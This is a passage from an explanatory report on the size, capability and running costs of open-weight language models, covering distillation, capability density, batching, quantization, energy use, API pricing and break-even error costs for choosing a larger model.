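| LAMBADA | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

The extra features cut the error by 3% to 28% across the tests, but most of the accuracy came from model size and amount of text. Among the extra features, the data mattered more than the architecture, especially the share of computer code. Models trained on a larger share of code scored better on programming and worse on language tasks such as HellaSwag, and a share of 15% to 25% balanced the two. Models trained on a larger share of ordinary web text scored lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

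These are correlations among models that differ in many ways at once, and few of the 92 have more than 50 billion parameters. The researchers therefore trained 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures of text. The results mostly agreed with the correlations, and a mixture with about 8% code worked best for language tasks alone. Each run covered only 10 billion tokens, so the experiment provides modest support.

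Training data can affect particular abilities far more than these averages suggest, as with the junk text in Allen-Zhu and Li's storage experiments and the multilingual training of Aya Expanse.

### Distillation from a larger model

Distillation means training a small model, the student, to match a larger one, the teacher. The simplest method, as Erdil describes it, is to have the teacher write a high-quality set of training text. A second method uses the teacher's probabilities and needs access to the model itself, which open weights provide. At each position in a text, the student's training lowers this quantity:

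distillation loss = Σ p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, where p(t) is the teacher's probability for that token and q(t) is the student's. The result is zero when the two match. Suppose a training text reads "The film was dull". Ordinary training rewards the student only for predicting "dull". The teacher might give "dull" 0.30, "slow" 0.25 and "boring" 0.20, so the student learns about three plausible endings from one sentence and gets more information from each token than it would in ordinary training.

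DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 2025 model, was trained on DeepSeek R1's written reasoning, including its solutions to problems like those in MATH-500. In one attempt at that benchmark, it beat Qwen2.5 72B, a model ten times its size, by almost 9 points.

Outside that kind of problem, the benefit of distillation can disappear. In the 2026 intent test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 scored 0.598, below both the base Llama 3.1 8B (0.632) and the tuned one (0.644). The test's limit of 20 output tokens may have lowered its score, since these models normally reason at length before answering. A distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored zero on MASSIVE because its thinking tokens used up the whole allowance. Distillation also doesn't increase the number of facts a student model's parameters can hold.

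*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compares several distilled or pruned models with the larger models they came from. Pruning removes the parts of a model that seem to contribute least. Only Gemma 2 9B had more ability per parameter than its parent, Gemma 2 27B. The others had less, including the Llama 3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, which Meta derived from Llama 3.1 8B. Xiao and colleagues suspect that developers did not train the smaller models for long enough. The lower figures do not show that distillation failed, because the paper does not make the fairer comparison with models of the same size trained without a teacher.

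### The Densing Law

The same paper proposes a way to measure how fast ability per parameter is growing. Xiao and colleagues call the measure capability density:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / parameters the model has

A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. The calculation takes three steps:

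1. The researchers trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a formula that gives their loss on test answers from their size and amount of training text.
2. These models were too small to score above chance on most tests. The researchers therefore used larger models from their own MiniCPM-3 series to fit an S-shaped curve from loss to score.
3. For each released model, they worked backwards from its score to a loss, and from the loss to the size that a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need.

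They did this for 29 open base models on five tests of exam knowledge, logic, maths and programming. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By late 2024 the best models had reached about 3. A line through the highest densities over time gave

ln(highest density) = 0.0073 × days + constant

so the highest density doubled every ln 2 / 0.0073 = 95 days. The version published in 2025 covers 51 models up to April of that year and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, ability per parameter grows nearly elevenfold in a year.

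The direction of the trend is convincing, but the exact rate is not. A density of 3 for Gemma 2 9B implies a reference model of 27 billion parameters, more than 30 times the largest one used to fit the size formula, and such formulas forecast poorly that far from their data. Estimating reference size from a test score is also unstable near the top of a test, where one extra point of accuracy can greatly increase the estimate. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers train on material resembling the tests, which inflates scores. One of the record densities belongs to MiniCPM-3-4B, from the researchers' own series. The trend line follows the best model at each date, so it is weak evidence about the typical one.

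Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise largely to more and better training text. Llama 1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about a tenth as many as Llama 3. Much of the growth in ability per parameter therefore comes from more training per parameter. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that, with the same amount of training computing, newer models mostly did no better than older ones except in maths.

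#### Skills and stored facts

The strongest objection comes from Li, who found that open models' factual recall at a fixed size has barely improved over time, if at all, whereas the Densing Law would predict a steady rise. Li argues that better training can fit a skill such as reasoning into fewer parameters, but a fact takes up the same space in any model. For example, if a school could plausibly have opened in any of 500 years, its founding year takes about 9 bits to store, however well the developer trains the model.

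Benjamin and Lawrence, the reviewers who posted as Sturb and LawrenceC, accept the flat trend but reject Li's claim to have falsified the Densing Law, because its proposers did not mean it to cover the recall of rare facts. That seems right, although one of the five tests behind the law is MMLU, which Xiao and colleagues themselves describe as knowledge-intensive. MMLU probably differs because it tests textbook knowledge, which appears so often in training text that even a small model can store it.

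### Comparing sizes fairly

A model's release date can make a large difference to its score. On the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use in April 2026, the original Qwen3 235B scored 20 and an update with the same number of parameters scored 30. Qwen3.5 27B, from the next generation, scored 42 with about a ninth of the total parameters. Google's scores also rose, from 10 for Gemma 3, released in March 2025 without thinking, to 32 for Gemma 4 31B with thinking turned off.

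Qwen3.5 27B also matched a larger model in the same series, a mixture-of-experts model with 122 billion parameters. Architecture probably explains the tie, since the two models share a developer and a generation, which makes date and tuning unlikely explanations. The 122B model uses only 10 billion parameters for each token, while the dense 27B model uses all 27 billion and so does more computing per token. Similarly, Qwen3 235B has only 22 billion active parameters. The 27B model needs much less memory than either of these models, but no less computing per token.

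Comparing models by size is fair only if they were released around the same time and trained similarly. Differences in score between models from different years mostly reflect improvements in training methods. Comparing a dense model with a mixture of experts also requires the mixture's total and active parameter counts.

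## What a larger model costs to run

A server needs memory for all of a model's parameters but uses only the active ones to compute each token. Whether total or active parameters affect the cost more depends mainly on how many people share the server. A busy provider can sell tokens from a model with 552 billion parameters for less than tokens from one with 27 billion, but a private user with few requests pays far more to host the bigger model.

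### Memory

A model needs memory for its parameters and for the conversations it is handling:

memory = total parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

A parameter takes 2 bytes at 16 bits, 1 byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. The table gives the memory needed for the parameters alone and the smallest number of Nvidia H100s that could hold them. The H100 is a common data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory.

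| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 54 GB (1 chip) | 27 GB (1) | 13.5 GB (1) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 552B | 1,104 GB (14) | 552 GB (7) | 276 GB (4) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8T | 5,600 GB (70) | 2,800 GB (35) | 1,400 GB (18) |

Published file sizes closely match this arithmetic. Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, lists that model at 304 billion parameters and 167 GB, or 4.4 bits per parameter.

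The working memory, called the key-value cache, stores intermediate results for every token of a conversation so that the model does not have to recompute them for each new token. Its size depends more on a model's design than on its parameter count. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a study of serving costs from Epoch AI, puts it at about 360 kilobytes per token for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts with 671 billion, compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 36 GB on the smaller model and 6 GB on the larger one.

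### Speed for one user

To write a token, the chip has to read every active parameter from its memory. This caps the speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

The H100 can read 3.3 terabytes per second from its memory. The table compares a dense 27B model with a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Precision | Dense 27B: read per token | Top speed | 16B active: read per token | Top speed |
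|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 54 GB | 61 tokens/s | 32 GB | 103 tokens/s |
| 8 bits | 27 GB | 122 tokens/s | 16 GB | 206 tokens/s |
| 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 244 tokens/s | 8 GB | 413 tokens/s |

The mixture is 1.7 times as fast at every precision. Erdil assumes that chips sustain about three quarters of their rated bandwidth, so real speeds would be lower for both models. The comparison also favors the mixture, because V4.1 Flash does not fit on one H100 at any of these precisions.

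Providers can exceed the single-chip limit by splitting a model over many chips, each of which reads its own share. The chips must exchange results several times in every layer, which takes longer with more chips. Taking both effects into account, Erdil finds that the top speed of a dense model falls roughly with the square root of its size. If Llama 3 8B runs at 400 tokens per second, this rule predicts 135 for a 70B model and 56 for a 405B model, which matched what the leading providers offered in 2024. A model 50 times larger is therefore about seven times slower, rather than 50 times slower as the single-chip formula would predict.

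### Why a busy server is cheap

A chip can read the parameters once and use them for many conversations in the same step. This is called batching, and it is the main reason hosted models cost so little.

When the dense 27B model runs at 8 bits on one H100, the chip reads all 27 GB of parameters once per step. It also reads 1 GB of cache for each conversation, assuming a conversation is 10,000 tokens long and needs 100 kilobytes of cache per token. In mid-October 2026 customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised rate was $3.53.

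| Conversations at once | Read per step | Speed for each user | Cost per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 GB | 118 tokens/s | $6.46 |
| 10 | 37 GB | 89 tokens/s | $0.85 |
| 53 (memory full) | 80 GB | 41 tokens/s | $0.35 |

Filling a chip with users cuts the cost per token to one-eighteenth of what it is with a single user, but each user gets about a third of the speed. Even then, the chip uses less than a tenth of its computing capacity because it spends nearly all its time reading memory.

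A mixture of experts gains less from a small batch, because different conversations need different experts. If each token uses one expert in s, and tokens pick their experts independently, a batch of b conversations needs this share of the experts:

share read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

Suppose that 5 billion parameters serve every token and that each token uses one in 50 of the other 547 billion. This gives a model the size of V4.1 Flash, with 16 billion active parameters. At 8 bits, and leaving out the cache, the reads per token come to:

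| Conversations at once | Dense 27B | 552B total, 16B active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 GB | 16 GB |
| 10 | 2.7 GB | 10.5 GB |
| 100 | 0.27 GB | 4.8 GB |
| 1,000 | 0.03 GB | 0.55 GB |

With one user the mixture reads less per token than the dense model, but with ten it reads four times as much. It catches up only when the batch is so large that computing takes more time than reading. By Erdil's formulas, a dense model on an H100 reaches that point at about 300 conversations, and this mixture reaches it at about 10,000, spread over all its chips. Beyond that point the cost per token depends only on active parameters, and the 552B model is cheaper. Few organisations other than large providers run that many conversations at once.

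Erdil also models complete serving setups, accounting for communication between chips and the speeds customers seem to prefer. The figures below assume 8-bit parameters, short conversations, an H100 at $2 an hour, and a small helper model that drafts tokens for the large one to check. They exclude the provider's profit.

| Model | Total / active parameters | Chips | Conversations | Speed for each user | Cost per million tokens |
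|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70B / 70B | 7 | 136 | 107 tokens/s | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B / 405B | 8 | 58 | 61 tokens/s | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B / 37B | 54 | 247 | 116 tokens/s | $1.10 |

DeepSeek-V3 has about half as many active parameters as Llama 3 70B but costs four times as much to run, because 247 conversations are too few to spread out the work of reading its experts' weights. DeepSeek-V3 is cheaper to run than the dense 405B model and nearly twice as fast.

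The same study shows that a server costs much more per token when it is mostly idle. The fastest arrangement for a single DeepSeek-V3 conversation uses 14 chips and generates 215 tokens per second. At $2 an hour per chip, that is $36 per million tokens, 33 times the cost per token with 247 conversations.

### Hosting a model yourself

Renting one H100 at $2.74 an hour costs about $2,000 a month, and Qwen3.8 27B fits on it comfortably at 8-bit precision. The developer's hosted version costs $0.50 per million tokens read and $3.00 per million written.

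An office that sends 1,000 requests a day, each with 3,000 tokens to read and 500 to write, would use 90 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens a month, and would pay $90 for the hosted model. The rented chip would be busy for about 35 hours of the month, or 5% of the time, but the office would pay for all 730 hours. If it could save up its requests and rent the chip only while it was working, it would pay about $96, about the same as the hosted price. The hosted price also falls for requests that can wait. The hosting company Doubleword charges $0.45 and $3.00 for immediate answers from this model, but $0.25 and $1.50 for answers within 24 hours, presumably because the delay lets it fill batches at quiet times.

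Self-hosting saves money only when the chip stays busy. Artificial Analysis lists an average price of $0.47 per million tokens for the hosted 27B model, so the $2,000 monthly cost of one chip would buy 4.3 billion hosted tokens. An organisation that needs more than that each month saves money with its own chip, provided that one chip can process that many. V4.1 Flash at 8 bits needs a server with eight H100s, which costs $16,000 a month. Its hosted price is also lower, so the break-even volume rises to about 87 billion tokens a month, 20 times as much. Some organisations will accept the higher cost of self-hosting because their data must stay on their own machines, and a small model is much easier for them to justify.

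Rental prices depend heavily on the chip's generation. According to *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), the median advertised price for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median for chips released between 2020 and 2023, which include the H100, rose only from $1.35 to $1.60.

### Fewer bits per parameter

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so quantization to 4 bits rounds each parameter to one of 16 levels, usually with a separate scale for each small group of parameters. It saves memory and also reading time. Erdil's cost estimates for Llama 3 70B show the effect of changing only the precision of the parameters:

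| Precision | Chips | Speed for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 13 | 83 tokens/s | $0.70 |
| 8 bits | 7 | 99 tokens/s | $0.37 |
| 4 bits | 4 | 122 tokens/s | $0.23 |

Erdil finds quantization most useful when it lets a model fit on a single chip or a single server.

Quantization often reduces accuracy only slightly, but the loss depends on the model and the method. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested models on questions about patient records. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 95.3% accuracy at 16 bits to 92.1% at 4 bits, while its peak memory use fell from 148 to 54 GB. (The parameters alone would take 140 and 35 GB.) At 8 bits the same model scored only 65.1%, and a reasoning model distilled into the same Llama design dropped from 94.8% to 11.2%. Eight bits preserve more detail than four, so these drops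 must come from how that particular 8-bit method treated the models. A quantized model is therefore worth testing, even at a precision that sounds safe.

#### A large model at 4 bits or a small one at 16

A user with 14 GB of memory can fit either a 27B model at 4 bits or a 7B model at 16 bits. Recent tests mostly favour the larger model. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a 9B model at 4 bits was faster and more accurate than a 4B model at 16 bits, and used less memory. Quantizing the 9B model from 16 bits to 4 lowered its score only from 81.3% to 80.0%. Quantization may still harm abilities that the study did not test.

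*Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) compared models on total memory, including the cache that grows with longer reasoning. A 4B model at 4 bits with 10,000 reasoning tokens beat a 1.7B model at 8 bits with 18,000. For models smaller than about 4 billion parameters at 8 bits, extra memory was better used for a larger model than for longer reasoning. Above that size, longer reasoning was the better use.

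Developers can also train a model at low precision from the start. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models trained this way and examined how to divide a fixed amount of memory between the number of parameters and the bits in each. Parameters with fewer bits each contribute less to the model, but more of them fit in the same memory. If a 4-bit parameter were worth 90% of a 16-bit one, for instance, four 4-bit parameters would take the memory of one 16-bit parameter and contribute as much as 3.6 of them. The paper concludes that the best choice is the lowest precision at which training stays stable, with the saved memory used for more parameters. The scaling law predicts loss, but the paper also reports tests on text-generation tasks, in which 1-bit parameters gave the best results for a fixed amount of memory. These findings may not hold for a model that a user compresses after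 downloading it.

Extra attempts may also make up for lost precision. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) found that the most compact versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a series of programming models, were about as accurate as the 16-bit originals. It also gave each model up to 50 attempts per problem and used test cases to choose among them. The extra attempts take time and energy, and they work only where there is a way to check the answer.

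A larger model is not always more accurate. In the Finnish test, Qwen3 30B at 16 bits took 62 GB and scored 95.1%, while the older Llama 3.1 70B at 4 bits took 54 GB and scored 92.1%. At 4 bits, the Qwen model needed only 20.5 GB and still scored 94.1%. The two models scored almost the same at 16 bits, but Qwen lost less accuracy when quantized to 4 bits. Quantization can also weaken recall of rare facts, which none of the tests in this section measures. In storage experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, quantization to 4 bits removed about two-thirds of a model's capacity for such facts.

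### Energy per answer

Energy use grows with model size much as memory reads do. In *Benchmarking Energy Efficiency of Large Language Models Using vLLM* (2025), energy per request rose almost in proportion to parameter count across the Pythia series, except that the 410-million-parameter model used about as much as the 1-billion one. Four models with different designs, each with about 3 billion parameters, used nearly equal amounts of energy.

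For larger models, *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) measures energy under realistic serving conditions. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) collects its results together with those of another test, the AI Energy Score:

| Model | Test | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | ML.ENERGY | 0.04 watt-hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B | ML.ENERGY | 0.21 watt-hours |
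| DeepSeek-V3 | ML.ENERGY | 9.3 watt-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | ML.ENERGY | 20.9 watt-hours |
| Llama 3.1 70B | AI Energy Score | 1.72 watt-hours |

The 405B Llama model has 5.8 times the parameters of the 70B one and used about five times the energy, although it ran at 8-bit precision and the 70B model at 16-bit. DeepSeek-R1 used more than twice as much energy as DeepSeek-V3, which is the same size, probably because R1's answers were longer. Answer length probably also accounts for most of the large gap in energy use between the DeepSeek and Llama models.

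The same 70B model uses 43 times as much energy in the last row as in the first. The AI Energy Score sends the model one request at a time, and *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that this can take far more energy per token than running a server at full load. Differences in questions and precision account for part of the gap. An energy figure for a model means little without information on how busy the hardware was.

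Electricity is a small part of the cost of running these models. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for the 405B model's answer costs about 0.003 cents, and the electricity for R1's costs about a third of a cent.

### What sets the listed price

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at $0.18 per million tokens and Qwen3.8 27B at $0.47, although the DeepSeek model has 20 times as many total parameters. The table shows other models from Artificial Analysis's lists of large and small open models.

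| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Listed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 billion | 6 billion | $0.09 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 428 billion | 23 billion | $0.10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | $0.18 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | 42 billion | $0.18 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 30 billion | $0.23 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | $0.47 |
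| Step 5 Preview | 600 billion | 27 billion | $0.54 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 36 billion | 3 billion | $0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | $0.90 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $1.54 |

Active parameters are a better guide to price than total parameters. Among the 12 models from different developers whose index scores appear earlier, leaving out one that its developer offers free, price has a rank correlation of 0.73 with active parameters and 0.37 with total parameters. The correlation with total parameters rises to 0.63 without Qwen3.8 27B, the only dense model in the group. Active parameters are still only a rough guide, since GLM-5.3 costs five times as much as MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has slightly more of them. Qwen3.6 35B has only 3 billion active parameters but costs more than the dense 27B model that succeeded it.

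This was different a few years ago. In December 2024, Erdil could estimate the size of closed models from their price and speed, reasoning that GPT-4o had to be much smaller than GPT-4 Turbo because it cost $10 per million output tokens instead of $30. The same reasoning would rank several of the models in the table in the wrong order of size.

#### What the column measures

The listed figure is a blend of three prices, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* explains:

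listed price = 0.7 × cached input + 0.2 × new input + 0.1 × output

Cached input is text that the provider has already processed, such as the earlier part of a long conversation. The provider keeps the working memory for it and charges less when the text comes back. The prices behind the two blends come from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)* and from its page on the Qwen model:

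| Price per million tokens | Cached input | New input | Output | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.18 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | $0.10 | $0.50 | $3.00 | $0.47 |

Active parameters explain part of the price gap. The Qwen model uses 27 billion parameters for every token, while V4.1 Flash uses 16 billion for each output token and 8 billion for each input token. The Qwen model therefore uses 1.7 times as many parameters for output but costs 2.5 times as much, and it uses 3.4 times as many for new input but costs only 1.7 times as much. Its cached input costs nearly 17 times as much, which reflects a pricing decision as well as hardware. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in July that DeepSeek discounts cached input by about 98%, compared with 90% for most of the industry. Alibaba discounts it by 80% on the Qwen model.

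#### Margins and competition

Because anyone can host an open model, prices for the same model vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B (Xhigh) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares ten hosts. One is free, and the other nine charge blended prices from $0.074 to $0.48. The hosts also differ in speed and precision, and the slowest takes 17 times as long as the fastest to finish a task. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* shows blended prices from $0.073 to $0.37 across 14 hosts for the first release of V4.1 Flash.

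The cheapest paid hosts charged almost exactly the same for both models. Some may be selling below cost to win customers, but the match still suggests that much of the gap between $0.18 and $0.47 comes from what the two developers choose to charge.

Hardware costs are low enough to allow such choices. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next 176B-A6B · Performance per Dollar* estimates from benchmarks that serving this model on Nvidia's B300 chip costs about $0.008 per million tokens with about 16 users at once, and $0.012 with about 10. The listed price is $0.09. The difference is not all profit, because a provider also pays for idle hours and staff, and the price and the cost estimates may assume different proportions of cached and new tokens. Erdil estimated from 2024 prices that hosts of Llama 3 charged less than twice their rental costs.

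### Cost per task

A buyer pays for tasks, and the number of tokens in a task varies as much as the price of a token:

cost per task = cached input × its price + new input × its price + output × its price

On the tasks in Artificial Analysis' main index, Qwen3.8 27B cost $3.53 per task at its highest thinking setting. V4.1 Flash cost $0.60 at its highest setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek*. Qwen3.8 27B therefore cost almost six times as much per task, although the models' listed prices differ by a factor of only 2.6.

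Cached input explains most of this. Over the whole index, the Qwen model read 9.87 billion tokens and wrote 128 million, or 77 read for each one written. The blended price is based on a ratio of nine to one. Most of the index consists of agent tasks, in which the model rereads the entire history at every step. If all that input had come from the cache, reading would have cost $987 and writing $384. At DeepSeek's prices, the same tokens would have cost $59 and $154, less than a sixth as much in total. With Alibaba's 80% discount on cached input in place of its own, V4.1 Flash's listed price would rise only from $0.18 to $0.22, but the bill for those tokens would more than triple.

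The number of steps matters for the same reason. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history and the model rereads the whole history every time, it reads 72,000 tokens in an 8-step task and 210,000 in a 14-step task. In the data engineering tests, Qwen3.8 27B typically finished in 8 tool calls, while other dense 27B models took 13 to 15 and were about as accurate.

Thinking tokens add only modestly to the cost of agent tasks. Turning thinking off for V4.1 Flash lowered its cost per task from $0.60 to $0.43, but accuracy fell sharply. The older DeepSeek V4 Pro cost more without thinking ($0.98 per task) than at the high setting ($0.85), perhaps because a model that does not plan takes more steps.

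When a task involves little rereading, the cost of running a model depends mostly on how many tokens it writes. In the April 2026 scores from Artificial Analysis, Qwen3.5 27B wrote 2.5 times as many tokens as the slightly larger Gemma 4 31B, so its price per output token would have to be 60% lower for the two to cost the same to run.

Long answers can make the smallest model the most expensive. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) had models act as scientists searching a synthetic biobank for drug targets. The researchers hosted five open models themselves and priced the chip time at $2.50 an hour. These are the figures for 60 episodes each:

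| Model | Tokens read | Tokens written | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 10.8 million | 2.1 million | 5.29 | $13.22 |
| Devstral Small | 18.8 million | 0.4 million | 4.76 | $11.90 |
| GLM-4 32B | 16.0 million | 0.6 million | 4.72 | $11.80 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.1 million | 0.5 million | 1.56 | $3.90 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 3.2 million | 0.5 million | 1.28 | $3.20 |

The 8B model cost four times as much as the 30B one because it read three times as many tokens and wrote more than four times as many. The 30B model is also a mixture-of-experts model with only 3 billion active parameters, which makes each token cheap. Qwen3 8B wrote about 112 tokens per second of chip time, roughly the speed of serving a single conversation, so the chips were probably far from fully used. A busier server would have lowered all five costs. A low token count is not always a good sign, because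 a model that gives up early also costs little to run.

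## When a larger model's extra accuracy is worth its cost

A larger model is worth paying for when the mistakes it avoids would have cost more than its extra price. The full cost of a task therefore includes the average damage from errors as well as the model's bill:

full cost = cost per task + error rate × cost of an error

The larger model has the lower full cost when:

gain in accuracy × cost of an error > extra cost per task

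Dividing both sides by the gain in accuracy gives the break-even error cost.

### A worked example

Suppose a small model costs 0.2 cents per task and gets 80% of tasks right, while a large model costs 2 cents and gets 88% right. Over 1,000 tasks, the large model costs $18 more and makes 80 fewer mistakes, which is $18 / 80 = 22.5 cents per avoided mistake. The large model is worth its extra cost if a mistake costs more than that.

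| Cost of an error | Full cost, small model | Full cost, large model | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 1.2 cents | 2.6 cents | small |
| 22.5 cents | 4.7 cents | 4.7 cents | equal |
| $1 | 20.2 cents | 14.0 cents | large |
| $10 | $2.00 | $1.22 | large |

When an error costs a dollar, running the small model accounts for only 1% of its total cost, including errors, so it hardly matters that the larger model costs ten times as much to run.

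The result is only as reliable as the measured gap in accuracy. If each model was tested on 500 tasks, the 8-point gap has a margin of error of about plus or minus 4.5 points, so the break-even error cost could be from 14 to 51 cents. The rule also assumes that the two models' mistakes are equally harmful on average.

Changing models has a fixed cost too. Executives interviewed in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) say companies have to choose a model and a host, test the model thoroughly and sometimes fine-tune it. If that work costs $8,000, a company that saves 1.8 cents per task by switching to the small model needs about 440,000 tasks to recover it, even if errors cost nothing.

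### When failures are easy to spot

Now suppose that the user can spot every failure at once, for free, and simply try again. This is roughly the situation of a programmer with a good set of automatic tests. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, it needs 1/p tries on average, so:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

The small model costs 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 cents per success and the large one 2 / 0.88 = 2.27 cents, so the small model now costs about a ninth as much. The cost of an error no longer matters because no error gets through.

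Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use this ratio to compare models. This comparison assumes every retry has the same chance of success as the first try. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, object that this holds only if each try is on a new question. An accuracy of 80% is an average over easy and hard questions, and a model that fails a question once will often fail it again.

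For example, the small model might always solve 70% of the tasks, solve another 20% half the time and never solve the last 10%. Its accuracy is still 80%. With up to five tries per task, it solves 89% of the tasks at 0.36 cents per success, whereas the formula wrongly implies that it would eventually solve every task. The small model is still far cheaper in this case because detecting failures costs nothing.

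#### Paying a person to check

If a person has to check every answer, the cost of checking belongs in the formula:

cost per accepted answer = (cost per attempt + cost of a check) / success rate

If a person paid $30 an hour takes 30 seconds to check an answer, each check costs 25 cents. Even with independent retries, an accepted answer costs 31.5 cents with the small model and 30.7 cents with the large one. The large model is cheaper whenever a check costs more than 17.8 cents, or about 21 seconds of the person's time. Zhou and colleagues found that people also miss errors, and each missed error adds to the small model's disadvantage.

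#### Handing failures to an expert

Erol and colleagues add a human expert as a fallback. They price each problem at the model's cost per success or the expert's fee, whichever is lower, so a problem the model never solves costs the expert's fee.

To apply this to the example, suppose that the small model always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest, and that the large model does the same with 88%. If the expert charges X cents, the average costs are:

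small model: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × X

large model: 0.88 × 2 + 0.12 × X

The two models cost the same overall when the expert charges X = 20 cents. Few experts charge so little, so the large model is usually cheaper, even though the small one has a much lower simple cost per success. The method still underestimates the cost of using either model, because it assumes that the user knows in advance which problems to send to the expert.

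### Putting a price on delay and refusals

Zellinger and Thomson extend the full cost of a task to include waiting time and refusals:

full cost = cost per task + price of delay × time + price of an error × error rate + price of a refusal × refusal rate

Each price is the most the user would pay to avoid one second of delay, one error or one refusal. If the user sets the prices of delay and refusals to zero, the formula reduces to the break-even rule.

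Delay can greatly raise the break-even error cost. If the large model in the example takes ten seconds longer and a person paid $30 an hour is waiting for it, the delay costs 8.3 cents per task. The break-even error cost then rises from 22.5 cents to (1.8 + 8.3) / 0.08, or about $1.27. For a job that runs overnight, when no one is waiting, it stays at 22.5 cents.

Refusals can also favour the small model. Suppose that 5 of its 20 failures per hundred tasks are refusals, which cost 10 cents each because a person takes over, while the large model never refuses. The large model then avoids only three wrong answers per hundred tasks, so it is worth its extra cost only if a wrong answer costs more than 43 cents.

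To test the framework, Zellinger and Thomson gave six models 500 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The three models that reason at length made far fewer mistakes than the other three but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. When delay cost nothing, the reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than 20 cents, according to the results section, or one cent, according to the abstract. Both thresholds are low, since redoing a five-minute task costs more than 20 cents at any wage above $2.40 an hour. When delay cost up to $5 a minute, the threshold was about $10.

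They conclude that companies automating meaningful work should usually choose the most powerful model available. The worked example supports this for any mistake that costs more than 22.5 cents. But the advice holds only if the larger model is more accurate. In the same experiment, Llama 3.1 405B did worse than the newer Llama 3.3 70B, so no error cost would have justified choosing the 405B model.

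#### Estimating the cost of an error

The cost of an error is usually the hardest number to find. Zellinger and Thomson estimate it for medical diagnosis from malpractice lawsuits:

- A successful lawsuit costs about $500,000.
- About two-thirds of lawsuits involve a real error.
- A doctor faces about one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses.
- About one diagnosis in 100 is wrong.

The chance that an error leads to a lawsuit is therefore (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100), or one in 1,500, and the expected cost of an error is $333. The paper also gives this figure as "about $1,000". Both figures count only legal payouts, so the cost to patients is probably much higher. Even at $333 per error, an 8-point gain in accuracy is worth almost $27 per diagnosis, while the larger model costs an extra 1.8 cents.

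### Bulk classification

Suppose a model labels a million short texts, reading 250 tokens per text and writing 500, most of them thinking tokens. At Qwen3.8 27B's prices of $0.50 per million tokens read and $3.00 per million written, each label costs 0.16 cents. GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, has a listed price 1.9 times as high, so each of its labels would cost about 0.31 cents.

Sada and colleagues measured the zero-shot accuracy of earlier releases of the same sizes, Qwen3.6 27B and GLM-5.2:

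| Task | 27B model | 753B model | Break-even error cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 97.8% | 98.0% | 74 cents |
| AG News, four topics | 89.0% | 88.2% | none, since the larger model is less accurate |
| 20 Newsgroups, 20 topics | 71.8% | 72.6% | 19 cents |

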